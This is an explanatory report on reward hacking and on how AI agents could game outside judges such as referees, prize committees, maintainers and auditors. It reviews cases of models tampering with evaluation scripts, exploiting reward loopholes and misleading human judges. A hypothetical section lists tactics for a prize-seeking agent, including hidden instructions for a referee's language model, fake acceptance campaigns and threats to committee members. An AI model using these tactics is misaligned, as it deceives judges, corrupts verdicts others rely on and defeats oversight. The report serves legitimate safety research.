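# How AI agents may game outside judges: prize committees, reviewers and auditors

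## What reward hacking is, and who the outside judges are

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score or a favourable verdict in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. Researchers know it mainly from training, where a computer uses a numerical score to adjust the system. A newer form involves verdicts from people and institutions. AI systems now write papers, prove theorems and propose changes to software, and referees, prize committees and project maintainers must decide what that work is worth. Most of these judges have no connection with the system's developer. A system that pursues good verdicts can get them either by doing good work or by manipulating the judge.

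### Scores and what they stand for

The problem stems from a training method called reinforcement learning. In each cycle of training, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or a second model gives each attempt a score, called the training reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

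OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear case. The company had trained its models to take on a "Nerdy" personality for users who chose that option. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward for this style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem, so the models learned to mention them more. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, goblin mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples that lacked the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness, but it had only a rough way to score it and rewarded goblins unintentionally.

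Every developer relies on proxies, which are things they measure in place of what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some common ones: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code. Developers have little choice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that nobody has an algorithm that defines truthfulness or safety, so the model receives a compressed version of what people want.

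Proxies caused trouble long before AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a car dealer who is paid by the number of cars sold will sell some at a loss. Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, which is closer to the subject of this report than monetary policy is.

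There is also a theorem. Write J_proxy(π) for the score that a behaviour π can expect under the proxy, and J_true(π) for its expected value under the real objective. The proxy is hackable if two behaviours π and π′ exist such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) while J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy can avoid this only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the real objective does, which leaves nothing to exploit, or if one of the two functions is constant, meaning that it gives every behaviour the same value. The theorem covers every possible behaviour, including ones that no training run would ever come across, so it guarantees that such a switch exists, but experiments are needed to show whether a given model finds it.

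### What counts as reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for much the same thing as reward hacking: behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It compares this to a student who copies the homework answers and learns nothing. In one example, a robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block over instead.

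The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sorts the mechanisms more finely. A model can exploit the errors of a learned scoring model, write code that passes only the tests it can see, or interfere with the software that runs the scoring. It can also put too little effort into qualities that nobody measures, which requires no hostile intent. The survey cites a comparison on a benchmark that gives models tools and openings to cheat. The Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a sibling that had gone through further reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. This suggests a link between reinforcement learning and exploiting loopholes, but the comparison covers only one model family under one protocol.

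For the purposes of measurement, NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knows that it is cheating. A score obtained that way no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does. This definition is convenient because the evaluator doesn't have to work out what the model was thinking. But as NIST acknowledges, it leaves out a separate problem that people care about, which is a model's willingness to go against the spirit of an instruction. Ignorance of the intent does not seem to fully explain reward hacking. Rogero reprints results from a 2025 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which a model hacked its task in 80% of attempts. The rate was 95% when METR added a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when it added "Please do not reward hack" instead.

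An early example of reward hacking with a human judge dates from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots without writing a scoring formula by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. The software inferred a reward function that would explain those choices, trained the robot on it, and then showed the person the pairs it was least certain about. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure a backflip. In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the evaluator to have a grip. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluator judge depth.

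Hovering happened to win comparisons and training strengthened it, so the behavior isn't evidence of cunning. Still, it left the object where it was and changed only what the judge saw, and the same pattern appears in all the cases that follow. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a specification always exists somewhere physical, whether as code on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that a system acting in the real world may be able to reach it there. They use the term "reward tampering" for changing the process that produces the score, as opposed to exploiting a flaw in it.

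### Agents and the people who judge their work

The robot hand's evaluator belonged to the training process. The judges of interest here do not, and they meet a different kind of system. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, count a system as an AI agent if it has four properties to a significant degree:

- autonomy: it makes consequential decisions without continuous input from a user;
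- goal complexity: it breaks a high-level objective such as "make money" into steps, with at least three tool calls on its own;
- interaction with its environment: it can choose tools and write to a computer, where a plain chatbot only converses;
- generality: it copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

They add that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and don't imply human-like intention. The same applies to "seek" and "persuade".

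An outside judge is a person, panel or program that is not part of the model's training and whose verdict on the agent's work has real-world consequences. The verdict is the decision to accept, reject, merge or certify the work, or to give it an award. The institutional reward is what institutions attach to the verdict, such as money, publication, credit, access or permission to deploy. This reward usually goes to the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent its task and runs it.

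| Judge | What the judge sees | What the judge decides | What a favourable verdict brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewer | A manuscript, sometimes with data or code | Whether to recommend acceptance, revision or rejection to an editor | Publication and credit |
| Grant panel | A proposal, a budget, the applicant's record | Which proposals to fund | Money for work that does not exist yet |
| Prize committee | Published work and the field's reaction to it | Whether to make an award, and to whom | Money and prestige |
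| Code maintainer | A proposed change, its description, test results | Whether to merge the change into the project | A place in software that others run; often more trust next time |
| Auditor or safety tester | Behaviour on chosen tests, plus logs and documents from the developer | Whether the system meets a standard | Certification, or permission to deploy |

None of these judges sees all of the work. A reviewer reads the manuscript but not the abandoned analyses behind it, and a tester sees a model only during the test. Each verdict is therefore a proxy. People take acceptance as a sign that a paper is sound, and a pass as a sign that a model is safe. The auditor, unlike the others, judges the agent itself. Any of the five may also give part of the reading to an LLM judge, a language model that grades or reviews work, which has loopholes of its own.

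### Agents already submit work to real institutions

Until recently this was hypothetical. By 2025, as Staufer and colleagues note, agents had begun to write papers that passed academic peer review. Most of the agents in their index do not, by default, tell third parties that they are AI, so a referee or maintainer may not know whether the author is a person or an AI. Agents have since put pressure on the maintainers of a software project and broken into outside systems during safety tests.

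Mathematics has moved fastest. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity. That is at least ten times the prize, which OpenAI has said it will not seek. The company wants recognition for its models, which is also an institutional reward. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy". On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most prestigious problem on the list, after about six weeks of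 work with Anthropic's AI.

The second proof came with a formal verification, meaning that a program had checked it step by step. Even so, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, is in no hurry. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, concedes that the prize rules date from a time when such checking was far less developed, but the institute still considers the principles behind them valid. It names two: correctness, and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A proof checker can help establish correctness, but deciding whether a proof has been broadly accepted requires a judgment about a community of people.

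### A running example: an agent told to win a prize

Suppose an operator's only instruction to a capable agent is to win a Millennium Prize for a problem that is still open. The operator wants the agent to prove the theorem and let recognition follow, but the instruction does not say so. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes this gap as the deployed counterpart of the one in training, because the prompt expresses only part of the user's intention and the agent acts on the prompt. This example also has a second gap, because the prize is only a proxy for a correct proof.

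The example is hypothetical. No AI agent is known to have manipulated a prize committee, and the agents behind the two recent proofs did the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out how the prize is awarded. The institute accepts no direct submissions. A solution must first appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication with a worldwide reputation. It must then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may judge acceptance by the number and quality of papers and conferences that discuss the solution, and by any awards it has received. If the institute finds that the solution merits detailed consideration, it convenes an advisory committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. After the committee reports, the institute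 decides whether to award the prize, and how to divide it if several people deserve credit. The rules provide for awards to persons, so the money would go to the person or people behind the agent.

At nearly every stage the agent could do something other than prove the theorem:

- **The problem.** It could prove a weaker or neighbouring statement and present it as the official one.
- **The manuscript.** It could write a long argument and bury the gap where a tired referee is unlikely to look.
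- **The formal proof.** It could exploit a bug in the proof checker, or give the checker a statement that differs subtly from the problem.
- **The journal.** It could pick an outlet for the weakness of its refereeing, or suggest referees who are likely to be lenient.
- **The referee's software.** It could hide instructions in the file for any language model that helps with the review.
- **The two-year wait.** It could flood the field with papers, citations and online comments under other names, so that acceptance appears general.
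- **The critics.** It could wear down or discredit a mathematician who reports an error.
- **The advisory committee.** It could try to learn who the members are and approach them, with flattery, favours or threats.
- **The credit.** It could play down earlier work on which the solution depends.

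## How gaming an outside judge differs from gaming a training reward

If the prize-seeking agent fooled a journal referee, the journal would publish the paper and nothing inside the agent would change. If the same model had gotten an undeserved high score from a scoring program during training, the training algorithm would have made it a little more likely to cheat that way again. Most research on reward hacking is about training, and only some of its findings apply to referees, committees and auditors.

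### Where each signal goes

Developers often train models with a policy-gradient method. *Policy Gradients*, a set of notes hosted by Stanford University, derives the basic version, called REINFORCE. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm replaces the old weights with new ones:

θ_new = θ + α · E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and α for the size of the step.
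- τ is one complete attempt at a task, and E is the average over many attempts.
- s_t is the situation at step t (for a language model, the text so far), and a_t is what the model does next.
- π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that action.
- ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely.
- R(τ) is the training reward for the whole attempt.

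Suppose a model tries a programming task twice during training. One attempt is honest and passes six of ten tests, scoring 0.6, while the other copies the expected answers into the code and scores 1.0. Most training implementations compare each score with a baseline, such as the average, which here is 0.8. The honest attempt counts for −0.2 and the cheating one for +0.2, so the update makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

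Write V for the verdict of an outside judge. V does not appear in the rule. That gives two definitions:

- **Gaming a training reward** is behaviour that raises R(τ), a number that enters the weight update, in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring.
- **Gaming an outside judge** is behaviour that makes a favourable V more likely in a way that defeats the purpose of the judging, where V changes something in the world and leaves the weights alone.

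Training gives a model many attempts and a correction after each batch, so the model can pick up a trick by accident, as the robot hand did. An agent that submits a paper gets one decision, often months later. Any trick it plays on the referee has to come from habits it learned in training or from reasoning about referees during the task. The agent can still learn from a rejection letter and revise its next submission, but it stores what it learns in its notes rather than its weights.

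### Tampering with the scorer and tampering with what it sees

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to analyse how an agent can corrupt its own reward. Arrows in these diagrams run from the agent's actions, through the things those actions affect, to the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from an action to the reward. A diagram can therefore show that an agent has no such reason to tamper with something, but not that it has one.

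Everitt and colleagues use a running example of a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around and is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area. In one version, the grid also contains the settings of the reward function, which set how much a rock and a diamond are worth. The settings start out wrong and reward rocks, but a user corrects them if the agent passes by. An agent that maximises its reward changes the settings itself so that rocks and diamonds both count as +1, and then collects both. They call this reward function tampering.

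In another version, the settings are correct, but the reward function's only information about the grid comes from the agent's camera. To get the most reward, the agent tapes pictures of diamonds over the whole lens and walks to the goal area. This is input tampering, and the robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object did something similar. Merely exploiting a badly written reward function is neither kind of tampering.

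The same diagram can include an outside judge. Let A be the agent's actions, S the state of the grid, and O what the reward function observes. Let Θ^R be the reward function's settings and Θ^O the relation between the grid and the camera image. For the outside judge, let W be the work, E the evidence that reaches the judge, J the judge's standards, attention and loyalties, and V the verdict.

| Route | Training reward | Outside judge |
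|---|---|---|
| Do the task | A → S → R: push a diamond into the goal area | A → W → E → V: prove the theorem and write it up |
| Change what the scorer sees | A → Θ^O → O → R: tape fake diamonds to the lens | A → E → V: report a computation that the agent never ran |
| Change the scorer | A → Θ^R → R: alter the settings so that rocks count | A → J → V: threaten the referee, or hide instructions for the referee's language model |

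The routes are the same as for a training reward, but the rest of the diagram differs in two ways. First, arrows now lead out of V to the operator who collects the money and to everyone who relies on the verdict. Second, the arrow from A to J is partly legitimate. An agent in the grid should not touch the settings, but a manuscript is meant to change a referee's mind. Because a path through J may be honest persuasion, we can't identify manipulation from the diagram alone.

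This also limits the remedies. Everitt and colleagues show that a designer can remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function by having the agent rate every future situation with its current reward function, so that changing the settings later gains it nothing. In one variant, the agent in the grid gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the settings. But the proof assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A referee's opinion is not private, because it affects money and careers. The proof also assumes that the designer chooses what the agent optimises, whereas an operator who asks for a prize has told the agent to optimise someone else's decision. The nearest counterpart would be an agent that counts only the approval a referee would have given before the agent approached her. That would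 rule out threats, but also persuading her with a good argument.

### Ownership, harm and repair

| | Training reward | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the signal | The developer | A journal, committee, software project or auditor |
| Who is harmed | The developer, who gets a worse model, and later its users | The judge, honest competitors and people who rely on the verdict |
| Can the developer see and correct the failure? | Often, because it can inspect and rescore every attempt | Often not, because it may never hear of the submission |
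| Does the judge adapt? | Only when the developer changes the scoring | Yes, without the developer |
| Can anyone undo the act? | Usually, by discarding that version of the model | Only in part |

Developers can watch reward hacking develop during training. *SimHack* (2026) tracks H_t, the share of attempts at training step t that contain reward hacking, and defines the onset t_50 as the first step at which that share reaches half. It aims to predict the onset before reinforcement learning begins, using the initial model, the rest of the training recipe and earlier runs under other recipes. The initial model's rate of hacking does not determine the onset, so a developer who tests only that model may not foresee later hacking.

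Another check, used in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), compares two judges. During training, a language model scores answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from a different family uses the same kind of list to grade answers to a separate set of questions. If the training judge's scores rise relative to the stronger judge's, the model being trained has probably learned to cater to the training judge. A constant bias in either judge cannot produce this signal, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount and doesn't affect how the gap changes over time.

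A journal has no such curves. It sees one manuscript, and its referees are usually the best judges it can get. The agent's developer could in principle check the agent's logs for signs of manipulation, but only if the agent runs on the developer's computers and someone knows what to look for. Even then, the developer can change only the agent, not the rules of an outside judge such as the Clay Mathematics Institute.

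A scoring program stays the same until the developer changes it, and changing it may only move the problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers find a hack and patch the reward model, and new forms of gaming then appear in qualities nobody was monitoring. People adapt on their own. A referee who has caught one invented citation will check the next list more carefully, and may warn colleagues. A failed attempt therefore makes later ones harder, which doesn't happen in training unless the developer steps in. But people can also become worse judges, since a long campaign can wear down a maintainer but not a scoring program.

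A developer that finds a hack in training can go back to an earlier version of the model, which takes some time and computing. When an agent fools an outside judge, a journal can retract the paper or a project can remove the code, but by then other researchers may have built on the paper and users may have installed the code. If a gamed audit leads a developer to publish a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

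### Paid raters inside training

Many developers train models on the judgments of paid raters, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the standard method. As in the backflip experiment, people compare pairs, here two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt. The inferred reward function, called the reward model, gives each answer a score r, so that

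P(raters prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The score r then serves as R in the weight update. By the definitions above, a paid rater is therefore part of training and at most partly an outside judge, even though she is a person whom a model can mislead. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's judgment, providing evidence, or exercising authority. A rater with authority is closer to a referee, because overruling her would defeat the purpose of asking her, whereas a rater who only extends the developer's judgment has no verdict of her own for the developer to respect.

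Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this difference, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. They hypothesised that a model trained on the automatic score would also get better at fooling people. They consider fooling people harder and more harmful than fooling the score, because people can reject bad output as long as they recognise it.

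Wen and colleagues trained small models, of about 7 billion weights each, on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model made for this task or a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and its reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers then recruited new judges: 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code. The judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct decisions. They looked at output for 250 questions in each task, from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

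| Training setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

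Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance, since the question had two possible answers. The judges kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540). The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. These judges had given no feedback in training, so the experiment directly measured how the effects of a training reward carry over to an outside judge.

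Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later weakened this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found serious problems in the question task. Training cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right, and the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

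Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the missing information again, accuracy hardly improved, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two setups, though they found that training also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real judges have little time to check long texts.

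The original judges did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It better supports the narrower claim that training can produce persuasive errors when the scorer cannot check the facts and the model cannot find them. This matters for outside judges because they rarely see all of the work. In separate research on why RLHF can make models overly agreeable, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which bias in the preference data biases the reward and then the model's behaviour.

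### A journal decision that becomes training data

Suppose a journal accepts an agent's flawed paper, and months later a developer trains a new model to write papers, using past acceptances as the reward. The journal's decision was originally an outside verdict, but it is now a training reward. Training teaches the new model whatever got the paper accepted, including any trick that fooled the referee. The agent that wrote the paper gains nothing from this, and the developer may have retired it by then.

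The delay gives the developer time to check which acceptances were deserved. Cursor has made this delay very short for a different kind of verdict, customers' reactions to its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns these reactions into training rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The signs of quality it tracks include whether a suggested edit stays in the customer's code and whether the customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

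Composer learned to exploit two loopholes. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor then counted invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

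Both tricks exploited the process that turned reactions into numbers and didn't depend on deceiving a customer, so they count as gaming a training reward even though the raw signal came from outside. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they notice when their work isn't getting done, while a simulated test has only its own score to expose a cheat. That is plausible for broken calls and needless questions, but much less reassuring for the kind of error that Wen and colleagues looked for, which users do not notice.

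### A benchmark that a third party runs

A benchmark is an outside judge if another organisation runs it and its score has consequences, such as winning customers. If a developer also trains on that score, the benchmark is a source of training rewards too. Chatbot Arena has been both. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use such crowdsourced feedback to evaluate, train and advertise their models. One user's vote can therefore affect both a model's public rank and the weights of its successor.

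Where the scoring program is stored also matters. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images, and left the evaluation script in a folder that the agents could edit. The prompt asked for a better score and did not mention tampering. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half the runs. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy outside the folder, successful tampering fell to zero, though the median run took 25–31% longer.

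The figure of one half is hard to interpret because it counts any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. It also pools two agent designs and is the same for both language models tested, so it might reflect one design that always edits the script and another that never does. The result about location is firmer. In scripted attacks, an outside scorer blocked tampering every time, but preventing the attacker from reading the test answers during training took a separate restriction. A third party that keeps its scorer to itself closes the route through J in the diagram but leaves the route through E open.

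### An audit that decides release

An auditor's verdict isn't used to update a model's weights, but it determines which models people will use. In an invented example, 80 of 100 candidate models are safe and pass the audit. The other 20 are unsafe, and the audit catches 15 of them. The developer releases the 85 models that passed, of which 5, or about 6%, are unsafe. The audit has therefore selected for models that look safe as well as for models that are safe.

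Now suppose the developer retrains the 15 failures until they pass. If retraining removes the danger, the audit has worked. If it only teaches those models to behave well on the audit's tests, all 100 get released and 20 of them are unsafe. The audit has then become a slow training reward and no longer filters anything out. It still counts as an outside judge only if the developer responds to a failed result by stopping the release rather than by training against the test.

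This is also the case where the agent itself has the most at stake. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also expect related motives, such as a drive to be selected for deployment.

### One failure or two?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* defines reward hacking as exploiting gaps in an evaluation system to score well without fulfilling the objectives of the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. This definition is so broad that getting an undeserved favourable verdict from a referee seems to be just another way to score well, and it may seem unnecessary to distinguish outside judges from training rewards.

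Both failures depend on a proxy, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to both because it requires only two functions that rank behaviours differently. An argument that merely sounds right can persuade a referee as well as a paid rater. Gaming a training reward may also lead to gaming outside judges, if flawed rewards teach a model habits that it later uses on people who had no part in its training. In that case, developers who fixed their rewards would also protect referees. How often this happens is unknown, and the errors in the experiment by Wen and colleagues make the answer less certain than it seemed in 2024.

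The fixes differ, however. In training, one organisation sees the failure, controls the score and can change the model. With an outside judge, the developer can change the model and the judge can change the judging procedure, but each may lack information the other has.

Developers and operators also have different interests. A developer whose model cheats in training gets a worse product and has a strong reason to fix it, but an operator whose agent fools a committee may get exactly what it wanted. If the operator of the prize-seeking agent cares only about the money, the agent fulfils its principal's objectives completely, so the broad definition doesn't cover the case, even though the agent has defeated the purpose of the prize. A definition that works for outside judges therefore has to refer to the purpose of the judging, whatever the operator wants.

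## Where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Everyone who submits a paper or applies for a grant is trying to influence a judge, and a good judge changes her mind when given good evidence. Influence becomes manipulation when it bypasses or corrupts the judge's assessment of merit. Philosophers have argued for decades about what counts as bypassing or corrupting, but they have mostly considered friends, spouses and politicians rather than referees.

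### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble explaining some cases that most people would call manipulation.

Subliminal advertising would bypass reason completely if it worked as people imagine, but ordinary manipulation rarely does. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone can manipulate them without hiding what he wants or how he is trying to get it. Other philosophers include any non-rational influence, but that definition would also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

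It also matters what has to stay hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that if the hidden part is how the influence was produced, then all unlabelled AI text is manipulative. An agent that doesn't disclose that it is an AI would then manipulate a referee even by sending her a correct and complete proof.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulation need not impair reasoning. In one of his cases, Jacques is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism in the hope that he will kill himself. Jacques reflects on the arguments, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation, even though James used only arguments and Jacques acted consistently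 with his own beliefs and values.

The best-known trickery account comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it is on something less relevant to the decision. This fits much of what an agent might do to a referee, such as drawing her attention away from the weakest step in a proof. But Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband, a terrible cook, who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats his lunch. He is only trying to get her to eat, not to give her a false belief or an inappropriate feeling.

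On one account, manipulation is pressure that goes beyond persuasion but falls short of coercion. This fits an example from medical ethics in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in without being convinced. It doesn't fit Shakespeare's Iago, who leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious but puts no pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation.

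An obvious solution is to count both trickery and pressure as manipulation, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978, but that leaves open what the two have in common. Others think no definition will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that seems wrong and ask whether that feature is a problem. This is easier with outside judges than with friends or spouses, because judging has a purpose that the influence can be compared with.

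Work on AI still tends to describe manipulation as bypassing reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says that manipulation, unlike persuasion, often works covertly or bypasses deliberate scrutiny. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass people's rational agency. Yet the constitution also rules out bribing people to convince them that something is true, and a bribe doesn't bypass reason. A referee who takes $10,000 to accept a paper may reason well about the money instead of the paper. Safeguards for outside judges should therefore protect the assessment of merit, which is narrower than reason in general.

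### What the agent acts on

An agent can influence a verdict at seven points, and most of them have honest uses as well.

| What the agent acts on | Honest use | Manipulative use |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Explain a difficult step clearly | Call the doubtful step routine and put it in a long appendix |
| Selection of evidence | Leave out failures that have no bearing on the claim | Report only the runs that worked |
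| Truth of the evidence | Report the measurements | Change them |
| Judging tool | Format the file so that software can read it | Hide an instruction for the referee's language model |
| Beliefs about who is speaking | Name the real authors and supporters | Invent supporters |
| The judge's interests | Leave them alone | Offer a bribe or make a threat |
| Rules or membership of the panel | Ask an editor to exclude a referee with a conflict of interest | Get a friend appointed without disclosing the connection |

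Honest and manipulative uses of presentation and selection differ in degree, and two sensible referees could disagree about which is which. They would be much less likely to disagree about inventing data or threatening a judge.

An agent that exploits the rules may not need to change the final judge's mind. Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him anyway. Similarly, if a journal's rules required the editor to accept any paper with two favourable reports, an agent that fooled both referees could get a flawed paper accepted even if the editor had spotted the error. The political scientist William Riker called such tactics "structuring the world so you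 can win", and his examples include gerrymandering and strategic voting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the line between changing a person's situation and changing her mind is not sharp. A threat to a referee does both, because it removes her option of rejecting the paper safely and it frightens her.

### The test of the informed judge

One way to tell honest persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the judge would stand by her verdict if she knew everything the agent had done to get it. Anthropic gives Claude a similar rule of thumb, that an attempt at influence is a red flag if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable disclosing it or expects the person to be upset on learning of it. The test is useful, but this simple version easily gives wrong answers.

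A bribed referee already knows about the bribe and is happy with her verdict. A referee who gave in to a threat also knows what influenced her, and she will probably defend the verdict for as long as the threat lasts. So we have to ask whether a judge with the same standards, but nothing to gain or lose, would stand by the verdict if she knew how it was obtained.

Another problem arises when the work is good. Suppose an agent submits a correct proof but, to be safe, hides an instruction to praise it. A referee who discovered this could check the proof herself and still accept it, while objecting to the attempt to manipulate her. The test should therefore be whether she would object to the method, not whether she would stand by the verdict.

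Informed judges can also object for bad reasons. A referee might want to withdraw her approval of a proof when she learns that an AI wrote it, even though she can find nothing wrong with it. Her objection should count only if it is relevant to the purpose of the judging. Who wrote the proof doesn't matter if the journal's only aim is to publish correct theorems, but it does matter for a Millennium Prize, which is awarded to people.

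Finally, a judge who should never have been appointed will still stand by her decision. If an agent gets the operator's friend appointed as referee, we learn nothing by asking the friend. A better version of the test is whether a properly chosen judge, with the same standards and no stake in the outcome, would accept this way of reaching the verdict, given the purpose of the judging.

This version is more lenient about motives than some philosophers are. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, and he counts this as manipulation. An agent that submits a valid proof only to win a prize is in much the same position. But a referee assesses the proof, not the author's motives, so under this version the agent isn't manipulating anyone. A grant panel has more reason to care about motives, because it pays for future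 work and wants to know whether the applicant intends to do it.

A well-known result in economics is harder to deal with. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that has two possible results, g and i:

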